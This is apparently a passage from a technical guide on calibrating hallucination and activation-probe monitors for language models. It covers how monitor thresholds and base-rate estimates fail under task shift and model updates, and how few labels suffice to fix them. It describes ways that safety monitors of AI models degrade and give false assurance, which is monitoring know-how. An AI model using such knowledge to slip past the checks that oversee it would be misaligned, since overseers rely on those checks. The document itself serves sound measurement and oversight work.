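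In the text of *PARALLAX*, all methods score between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the results table lists one at 0.39 and another, which compares hidden states across ten sampled answers, at 0.78. RAGTruth provided only 500 answers, 100 of them for testing. With so few test answers, an uninformative detector could easily score anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62, and a weak but real signal could go unnoticed. The human labels came with the dataset, so Llama-3.3-70B was presumably reading answers that other models had generated.

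Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested one of their probes on datasets it wasn't trained on. The version trained on HaluBench had an AUROC of 0.80 on HaluBench, 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth. The version trained on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.31 on HaluBench.

Format alone can produce a large drop in AUROC. HaluEval, another of the six datasets, supplies ready-made answers. A simple comparison of the texts reached an AUROC of 0.98 without access to activations. The probe scored 0.96 on these answers but only 0.62 on answers the model generated itself. A monitor calibrated on ready-made answers may therefore be far less useful in operation than its test results suggest.

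### What the formulas return when a monitor cannot rank

If a monitor's scores carry no information about errors on the new task, its true-positive and false-positive rates on that task are equal. The alarm share then equals the same rate, whatever the base rate. If a team measures both rates on the new task, the adjusted count is undefined because it divides by the difference between them, which is zero.

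A team that keeps the old rates gets no such warning. If the monitor now flags 30% of answers at random, the usual rates of 72% and 10% give an estimated error rate of (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.62 = 32%, whether the true rate is 5% or 90%.

EM has the same problem. In the earlier example with high, middle and low score groups, if both classes split 40%, 20% and 40% on the new task, EM estimates the error rate as 50% whatever the true rate is.

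Most of the transfers described above were slightly better than chance. Suppose the scores again follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold flags 10% of correct answers in both settings. An AUROC of 0.783 then corresponds to a true-positive rate of 43%, and an AUROC of 0.563 corresponds to 15%. The table shows the adjusted count a team would get if it still used the 43% and 10% rates.

| True-positive rate on the new task | Estimate when 20% are false | Estimate when 60% are false |
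|---|---|---|
| 43%, as before | 20% | 60% |
| 15%, weak transfer | 3% | 8% |
| 10%, no information | 0% | 0% |
| 5%, ranking reversed | −3% | −9% |

When the monitor transfers weakly, a true error rate of 60% looks like 8%. Measuring the monitor's new true and false positive rates would remove this bias, but the monitor still wouldn't be useful for estimating the error rate. Because the two rates are only about 5 points apart, an estimate from 1,000 unlabelled answers has a standard error of about 22 points.

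### Corrections designed for a different kind of shift

The adjusted count can also go wrong when a classifier still works on new data. In *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025), Moreo tested such methods under two kinds of change. For prior shift, Moreo resampled the classes in ten datasets. For covariate shift, Moreo trained classifiers to recognise positive reviews on one website and used test samples with a growing share of reviews from another. The second test is closer to a change of task because the texts are different.

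Classifiers based on the language model BERT were trained on IMDb film reviews and tested on mixtures of IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes reviews. Counting the predicted positives gave estimates of the share of positive reviews that were off by 4.5 percentage points on average, and averaging the predicted probabilities gave estimates that were off by 2.7 points. Three methods designed for prior shift, including EM and the probabilistic version of the adjusted count, were off by 12 to 15 points. Across all the tests, the methods that did best under one kind of shift tended to do worst under the other. Moreo concludes that users need to know which kind they are facing.

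The review test favours the uncorrected methods because all three datasets were half positive and half negative, so the share of positive reviews hardly changed. A method that always answered 50% would have been off by only about 2.5 points, due to chance variation in samples of 250 reviews.

TransCal, the calibration method that did best overall on the reviews, was also off by 2.5 points in the example above. It did badly under prior shift, where the true share could be anything from 0% to 100%. It was off by 15 to 24 points, while always answering 50% would have been off by 25 on average. TransCal may have done best on the reviews mainly because its estimates stay close to 50%.

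The review test shows that a correction for prior shift can indicate a large change in the base rate when only the texts have changed. It does not show that uncorrected averages would work if a new task changed both the texts and the error rate. Both changed in *HalluScan*, where thresholds failed to transfer between domains with very different error rates.

A team also cannot avoid the problem by recalibrating its scores without labels. Moreo proves that a perfect method for estimating class shares could be turned into a perfect calibration method, and vice versa. To calibrate a score of 0.3, for example, a team would estimate what share of the answers with that score is false, which is the original problem on a smaller set of answers.

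### Frozen probes after a model update

When the model changes but the task does not, the hidden states can change even though the questions and labels stay the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models in twelve ways and tested the frozen probes again on the same prompts. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information in a prompt, and requests that are unsafe rather than ones that only sound unsafe. None were trained to detect hallucinations.

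Some updates quantised the model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA adapters, which were either kept separate or merged into the weights. QLoRA trains the adapters on a quantised model. The table covers 2,520 cells, each a combination of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample.

| Update | Cells | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
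|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The 2,520 cells are far from independent. They come from two models and four sets of prompts, the five training samples for each probe overlap heavily, and separate and merged adapters damaged almost exactly the same probes. But the gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is large and appears in both models.

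How much worse a probe got depended on what it detected. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of the cells for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for unsafe requests. Fine-tuning a model on the behaviour that a probe monitors did not affect the probe consistently. Training a model to remove personal information made the probe for personal information much worse, while safety training barely affected the probe for unsafe requests. It is therefore hard to predict how a hallucination monitor would perform on a new version of a model trained to hallucinate less.

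Even a moderate drop in AUROC can bias the adjusted count. For personal information, the median AUROC was 0.85 and the median drop was 0.09. Under the bell-curve assumption, with the false-positive rate fixed at 10%, that drop lowers the true-positive rate from 57% to 39%. If the true base rate were 20%, adjusting the count with the old rates would then give an estimate of 12%. A nearly unchanged AUROC, as after quantisation, does not guarantee that a frozen threshold keeps the same true-positive and false-positive rates.

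The main experiments used probes that read the last token of the prompt, but in a small comparison of 12 cells, AUROC fell more for probes that read the response (0.08) than for probes that read the prompt (0.03). A developer's new release may involve much more training than a small adapter, so these results may understate how far hidden states move between versions.

Duan also trained a model to predict, before an update, which probes would get worse. For kinds of update it had not seen, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual changes, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. For kinds of monitor it had not seen, the gap was smaller, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.62. Such predictions can help a team decide which monitors to check first, but they cannot replace the check.

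### Realigning the hidden states

Fine-tuning usually moved the information in the hidden states without destroying it. After Duan retrained 42 of the probes on the updated models, those probes regained a median of 98% of the AUROC they had lost.

Retraining requires labels, so Duan also tried a repair that doesn't. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models to get a pair of hidden states for each prompt, then used these pairs to fit a map for each layer that turns new hidden states into approximations of the old ones. The frozen probe is then applied to the mapped states.

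In a separate set of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them. The standard was lenient: a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or reached an AUROC of 0.70. But the probes for personal information returned to AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.86, about the same as before the update. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs made the probes worse, so the map needs correctly matched pairs.

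For these monitors, the same prompts keep the same labels after an update, because a harmful request is still harmful. But whether a question will be answered correctly depends on the model. If the new version has learned an answer the old one lacked, its hidden state should be different, and a map that makes the new state resemble the old one will remove some of that difference.

The simplest possible map adds one vector to every new hidden state so that the overall averages match. Let m be the average hidden state of correct answers in the old model, δ the difference between the averages of false and correct answers, and c the drift that the update adds to every hidden state. If δ itself stays the same, the overall averages are

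old average = m + π·δ

new average = m + c + π′·δ

Matching them subtracts c + (π′ − π)·δ. Only c should be subtracted, because the second term is the change in the error rate that the team wants to measure.

Suppose the base rate rises from 20% to 40%, and the update also raises every probe total by 0.3 standard deviations. The monitor originally caught 72% of false answers and flagged 10% of correct ones. The table gives two estimates of the new base rate. The second uses the average of the probe's totals before the logistic function is applied.

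| Treatment of the new hidden states | Adjusted count | Estimate from the average total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 56% |
| Matched to the old overall average | 26% | 20% |
| Corrected for the drift alone | 40% | 40% |

Matching the averages replaces an overestimate with an underestimate. The estimate from the average total equals the old base rate, whatever the new rate is. The adjusted count is slightly better but misses 14 points of the 20-point increase.

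How serious this is depends on how much of the hallucination signal lies in δ. Lee, Seo and Lim argue that δ dominates. The position along δ alone gave an average AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.95 for a linear probe on the full hidden state. Detection fell to chance when they removed δ, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing δ gives both classes the same average, which leaves a linear classifier almost nothing to work with. A small neural network, which could have used other patterns, did no better than the linear probe, and this is stronger evidence.

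Their finding comes from ready-made answers and may not apply to answers a model generates itself. When they applied δ from ready-made answers to 817 answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.48, about chance. But matching averages is a problem even if δ is only part of the signal. Any useful linear probe gives false answers a higher average score than correct ones, so the overall average rises with the base rate of false answers.

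A more flexible map can have the same flaw. If a team fits it by least squares with a constant term, the mapped states have the same average as the old states on the prompts used for fitting. Duan does not specify whether the map includes a constant term, and did not test the map on a monitor whose labels change with the model.

Using a fixed set of finished answers would avoid most of this problem for a probe that reads answers. Both models would read the same text, and a statement's truth doesn't depend on which model reads it. The fitting data would then have the same base rate for both models, so matching the averages would remove only the drift. A probe that reads prompts has no equivalent fix, because its labels describe what the model is about to do.

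### Using one model to check another

Having a new model read old answers will only work if a probe can handle text its own model did not generate. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes reliably detected hallucinations in other models' outputs. The AUROC of 0.48 in the test by Lee, Seo and Lim is a reason for caution, but that test used a single direction from ready-made answers, while Obeso and colleagues trained full probes on text from language models.

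This suggests a way to avoid drift altogether. A team could permanently freeze one open model and its probe, and run them on the answers of whatever model is in use. Updating the model in use would not change the frozen model's hidden states. This would also work for commercial models whose activations are inaccessible, though a second model would have to process every answer.

The class-conditional distributions could still change, because a newer model may make different mistakes. The newer model may also have learned facts that the frozen model has not, so the frozen model might flag correct but unfamiliar names and raise the false-positive rate. A frozen model that receives only the question also cannot estimate how likely a different model is to answer it correctly.

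A team that prefers to monitor the new model directly can reuse its labelled answers from the old one. Obeso and colleagues found that labelled answers from one model can train effective probes on others, so the team can run the old answers through the new model and train a new probe on the resulting hidden states, without any new labels. But true-positive and false-positive rates measured this way describe the old model's mistakes, and the team needs labelled answers from the new model to check whether they still apply.

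## Setting and checking the alarm threshold with a few labels

A team that labels answers from the target setting can count the errors directly and see how the monitor scores false and correct answers there. If around 20% of answers are false, about 300 random labels are enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points and to set a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Tracking changes of one or two percentage points takes a thousand labels or more.

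### What only labels can show

A monitor can flag the same number of answers after the error rate has doubled, as in the earlier example of the prompt-reading probe, so its scores alone aren't enough to detect such a change.

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They construct two target settings that have identical inputs and scores but different labels, and so need different thresholds. Without target labels, any rule that is safe in both settings is too cautious in one of them, however much unlabelled data is available. The proof allows for any kind of shift, but under pure prior shift, labelled source data are enough to set the thresholds.

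### How many labels a base rate needs

The simplest way to estimate the error rate π is to label a random sample and count the errors. With n labels, the 95% interval extends about 1.96·√(π(1 − π)/n) to each side. The table shows how many labels it takes to reduce this margin to 2 percentage points, and how many fewer we could use with monitor A from the earlier examples.

| True base rate | Random labels | Labels chosen by score |
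|---|---|---|
| 5% | 457 | 285 |
| 20% | 1,537 | 959 |

Estimating the lower base rate takes fewer labels, but a margin of 2 points is wide for a rate of 5%, since the interval runs from 3% to 7%. Narrowing the margin to half a point takes about 7,300 random labels.

Choosing answers by score saves labels only if the team records how likely it was to pick each answer. Suppose monitor A has sorted 1,000 answers by score into top, middle and bottom groups of 200, 300 and 500, and the team labels 100 from each. It finds about 60, 20 and 4 errors, which is 28% of the labelled answers, although the true rate is 20%. To correct the estimate, the team counts each label as two answers in the top group, three in the middle and five in the bottom. This gives 120 + 60 + 20 = 200 errors out of 1,000, or 20%.

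The savings in the table come from giving 31% of the labels to the top group, 38% to the middle and 31% to the bottom, which favours groups that are large or have an error rate close to one half. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses a similar idea, labelling mainly the cases where a model is uncertain and relying on the model's predictions elsewhere. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that this can give very noisy estimates when the uncertainty scores are poor. If monitor A could no longer rank answers, the split above would need 17% more labels than a random sample.

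*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It picks posts with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score plus a small constant. The constant gives even the lowest-scoring posts some chance of selection. A team with a hallucination monitor needs the same safeguard to find the errors that the monitor misses.

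The weights also create a risk that a single label will distort the estimate. If the team picks an answer that had a 1 in 500 chance of selection and it turns out to be false, that label counts as 500 errors. Dobi and colleagues therefore track how much each item contributes to the estimate and have experts recheck the most influential ones when the rate jumps.

Errors in the labels also matter. As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues apply the adjusted count to the labels when the labeller's false-positive rate exceeds a tenth of the measured base rate. For a measured base rate of 5%, that limit is 0.5%. The false-positive rate of Obeso and colleagues' automatic labelling was far above that limit, so a team would need to correct such labels or check them by hand.

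### Combining labels with alarms

A team can also combine a random labelled sample with the monitor's alarms on unlabelled answers. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that starts from a cheap estimate and uses the labels to correct it. With the alarm share as the cheap estimate, the formula is

base rate = alarm share (unlabelled) − [alarm share − error share] (labelled)

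Suppose a monitor flags 22.4% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. In a random sample of 200 labelled answers, it flags 45 (22.5%), but only 40 of the 200 (20%) are false, so the share flagged is 2.5 points too high. The corrected estimate of the share of false answers is 22.4 − 2.5 = 19.9%. The method requires no assumption about the monitor's error rates, but the labelled answers must be a random sample from the target setting.

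*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight λ, which controls how much the alarms count:

base rate = error share (labelled) + λ·[alarm share (unlabelled) − alarm share (labelled)]

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the labelled answers, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that λ = 1/(TPR − FPR) gives the adjusted count. For the monitor above, that λ is 1.61, but a λ of 0.56 gives the most precise estimate. The table gives standard errors, in percentage points, for a base rate of 20%, 200 random labels and 10,000 unlabelled answers. Both monitors have a false-positive rate of 10%.

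| Method | Monitor with a TPR of 72% | Monitor with a TPR of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Adjusted count | 3.9 | 12.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| PPI++ | 2.3 | 2.8 |

With the better monitor, PPI++ with 200 labels is as precise as about 306 labels without it. With the weaker monitor, it gains almost nothing but, unlike the other two methods, doesn't reduce precision. PPI++ was also more precise than the adjusted count on real data. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred one language model's answers to another's, using a language model as judge and a tenth of the human votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide on average for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points for the adjusted count.

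Fiedler compared the two methods when a team reuses a judge's error rates from one model for another, such as after a model update. Fiedler estimated the difference in accuracy between two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points with each of two judges.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
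| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Adjusted count, same rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Adjusted count, separate rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The adjusted count with shared rates was worse than no correction, and the true value was well outside its 95% intervals. The judges were much worse at recognising errors in Gemma's answers (TPR − FPR of 0.09 and 0.18) than in Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). With separate rates, the intervals no longer excluded the true value, but they were about 100 points wide. PPI++ correctly identified which model was ahead but overestimated its lead. With judges this weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled sample, so an unlucky sample may explain the error.

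On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judges' quality did not differ significantly between them. But the adjusted count with shared rates put Gemma 9 and 6 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero, while PPI++ put it about one point behind. So a team can't assume that its monitor's old error rates are safe to reuse just because it finds no significant change in them.

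### A threshold with a guaranteed false-positive rate

The usual way to keep false alarms below 5% is to choose a threshold that flags 5% of the labelled correct answers. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) reports simulations in which the actual false-alarm rate then exceeded 5% about half the time. This happens because the highest scores in a sample are, by chance, too low about as often as they are too high. A team that wants to be 95% sure of staying within the 5% limit needs a higher threshold.

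The highest possible choice is the top score among m labelled correct answers. Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all correct answers exceed. The false-positive rate is above 5% only if the threshold is below t, which means that all m answers scored below t. Each does so with a probability of 95%, so if they are independent, the probability that all do is

0.95^m

This probability is 5.1% for 58 answers and 4.8% for 59, so the team needs at least 59 independent correct answers. With fewer, even setting the threshold at the highest score can't give the guarantee, and *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that no lower score can either. The minimum is 29 answers for a 10% budget and 299 for a 1% budget.

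With more labels, the team can choose a lower threshold and catch more errors. The table shows rates for a typical sample, assuming bell-shaped scores and a monitor that catches 72% of errors at a 10% false-positive rate.

| Labelled correct answers | Threshold for a 5% budget | False-positive rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | Highest score | 1.2% | 34% |
| 100 | 2nd highest | 1.7% | 40% |
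| 372 | 12th highest | 3.1% | 50% |
| Unlimited | Exact 5% point | 5% | 59% |

The labelled answers must be a random sample of correct answers from the target setting, and the probe must not have trained on them. Answers that a team picked by score can't be used without further correction, and 59 entities from six long answers don't count as 59 independent samples. Labelling also takes longer when correct answers are rare. If 93% of answers are false, as for TruthfulQA in *HalluScan*, a team would need to label about 840 random answers to find 59 correct ones.

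### Conformal methods and prior shift

Conformal prediction offers a weaker guarantee that needs fewer labels. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, compare each new score s with the scores of n labelled legitimate cases, which for a monitor are correct answers:

p = (1 + number of labelled scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

If the monitor raises an alarm when p is at most 5%, its false-positive rate averages at most 5% over possible labelled samples. Nineteen correct answers are enough to set this threshold, but using the highest of their 19 scores gives a true false-positive rate above 5% in 38% of samples.

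Bista and colleagues tested the method on email filters with a false-alarm target of 1%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, a threshold chosen on validation data flagged 4% of legitimate emails, because the model's scores took only 11 different values. The conformal threshold flagged 0.8%, but the detection rate fell from 94% to 88%. If the scores of legitimate cases change, the limit on false alarms rises by the total variation distance between the old and new scores, so a distance of 0.05 raises a 5% limit to 10%. Bista and colleagues advise collecting new labels after every update to the classifier.

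*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) adapts conformal methods to prior shift. The output is a set of plausible labels instead of an alarm. For a hallucination monitor, the set would be "false", "correct" or both. A reweighted version uses the ratio of each class's new share to its old one to limit how often the set misses the true label across all answers combined. The guarantee is exact only if a team knows these ratios. If the team estimates them, the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* shows that the team has to allow for the estimation error.

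A monitor can also meet a limit on its overall error rate while failing on one class of answers. If 5% of answers are false, a monitor that labels every answer as correct is right 95% of the time but misses every false answer.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a version with a separate limit for each class, which needs no ratios. With monitor A and a limit of 10%, the top group gets the label "false", the bottom group gets "correct", and the middle group gets both. Only 10% of false answers are in the bottom group and only 10% of correct ones are in the top group, so the limit holds at any base rate. But it doesn't guarantee precision. At a base rate of 5%, still only 24% of the answers in the top group are false.

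This version needs labels from both classes. To set a 5% limit for each class with 95% confidence that both limits hold, Han and colleagues' method requires at least 86 labeled answers per class. If 5% of answers are false, finding 86 false ones takes about 1,700 random labels.

Both versions assume prior shift, so if the monitor starts to miss a new kind of error, the limit on false answers no longer holds.

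### High AUROC, weak detection

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) audited activation monitors with guaranteed thresholds. The monitors were designed to detect things other than hallucinations, but the same statistics apply. Two monitors that combined activations with text features had excellent AUROCs.

| Target | AUROC | Labelled negatives | Caught, 5% budget | Caught, 10% budget |
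|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 0.957 | 69 | 64% | 74% |
| Coming refusals | 0.935 | 372 | 72% | 78% |

At the 5% false-positive budget, the high-stakes and refusal monitors both fell short of Gao's minimum detection rate of 80%. The high-stakes monitor fell short partly because it had too few labels. With only 69 negatives, the threshold had to be set at the highest negative score, and the false-positive rate on the test was 0.7%. The refusal monitor had plenty of negatives, and Gao attributes its weak detection mainly to overlap between the classes at high scores. Another monitor, which averaged activations over the whole input, had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 positives at the 5% threshold.

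In the third setting, a tool-using agent, the false-positive rate exceeded its budget. Gao set thresholds for a 10% budget using 100 negative cases, but the monitor flagged 18.7% of negative test cases with activations alone and 20.0% with text features added. If the test and calibration cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been only about 0.2%. The probe and threshold were unchanged, so the scores of negative cases had probably shifted between the calibration tasks and the test tasks. The guarantee accounts for chance variation in the labelled sample, but not for a shift like this.

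In the fourth setting Gao had only 23 independent negatives, too few for either budget, and set no threshold.

### More alarms in longer answers

An alarm budget also depends on how many chances a monitor has to raise an alarm. If n entities are all correct and each independently has a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^n.

| Correct entities in the answer | Chance of a false alarm |
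|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

Entities in the same answer are usually not independent. If each of ten entities has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm, the chance that at least one does can be anywhere from 5%, if they all trigger alarms together, to 50%, if no two ever do.

If a new setting makes answers twice as long, the share of answers with an alarm can rise from 40% to 64% even though the threshold, the monitor and the error rate per entity stay the same. A team that counts flagged answers could mistake this for a rise in that error rate.

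The team can limit false alarms per answer by calibrating on the highest score in each of at least 59 fully correct answers of the usual length. This lowers detection. With ten independent entities per answer, a 5% limit per answer allows a false-positive rate of only 0.5% per entity, so the monitor in the table of guaranteed thresholds would catch about 24% of false entities instead of 59%.

A monitor that can raise an alarm at every token has even more chances to be wrong. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how many tokens pass between the start of a hallucination and the alarm. The test used 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, 943 of them with hallucinations. The detectors read features of the text and token probabilities, not activations. The fastest one keeps a running total:

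Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log-odds of token t − k)

The detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Because of the constant k, the total tends to fall on faithful tokens and rise on hallucinated ones. The table shows the results when each detector raised an average of one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens.

| Detector | Hallucinations caught | Average delay when caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, token by token | 31% | 30.8 tokens |
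| Nonlinear classifier, token by token | 40% | 17.9 tokens |
| Recurrent network | 30% | 13.4 tokens |
| Recurrent network with running total | 24% | 11.5 tokens |

The fastest detector caught the fewest hallucinations. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay until the end of the answer, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens, compared with a theoretical minimum of about 1.3 tokens for these features.

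Even this performance required allowing frequent false alarms. The answers were about 120 tokens long, so at one false alarm per 100 tokens, roughly 70% of fully faithful answers would contain at least one if tokens were independent. Itkin calculates that limiting false alarms to 1% of faithful answers would require a rate of about 1 in 10,000 tokens. Allowing more false alarms did not always improve detection. At one per 50 tokens, the fastest detector's delay fell to 9.0 tokens, but it caught only 19% of hallucinations, probably because the test counted only the first alarm, which was more often a false one.

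### A procedure for a new setting

These results suggest the following procedure.

1. Log the temperature, top-p, thinking mode, model version and prompt template with every score. Store the scores unrounded, and keep the token probabilities, which make it possible to reweight old labels after a change of temperature.
2. Keep a separate threshold for each setting, together with the labelled scores behind it.
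3. In a new setting, test whether the scores fit a mixture of the two old distributions, one for false and one for correct answers.
4. If they fit, estimate the new base rate without labels and correct the scores and threshold. Skip this step for a prompt-reading probe after a change of temperature, because its scores don't change.
5. If they don't fit, label a random sample from the new setting.

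With 300 random labels, an estimated base rate of 20% has a margin of error of 4.5 points. PPI++ reduces this to 3.7 points if the team has a good monitor and 10,000 unlabelled answers. About 240 of the labelled answers will be correct, and setting the threshold at the seventh-highest score among them guarantees a false-positive rate of no more than 5%. The team can also use the labels to recalibrate the scores, which helped Iqbal and colleagues far more than EM alone.

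The mixture test works because prior shift changes only the proportions of the two distributions, as *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) explains. The team sorts the scores into groups, finds the base rate that fits best, and compares the expected and observed counts with a chi-squared test. Monitor A's middle group holds 30% of the answers at any base rate, so a share below 27% or above 33% among 1,000 new answers would be a warning that more than the base rate has changed. If the old distributions come from only 100 labelled answers per class, the range widens to about 22–38%, and the test misses most moderate shifts.

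Even with unlimited data, the test can't detect a change that looks like a new base rate. Suppose 20% of answers are false, but half of these errors are of a new kind that the monitor scores like correct answers. The scores then perfectly fit a mixture with a 10% base rate, so both the adjusted count and EM return 10%. Labeling 100 random answers would usually reveal the problem, because about 20 would be false instead of the expected 10. The test can also wrongly pass after a model update if the team has realigned the new hidden states to match the old ones. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) states that nobody can verify an assumption such as prior shift without labels from the target setting.
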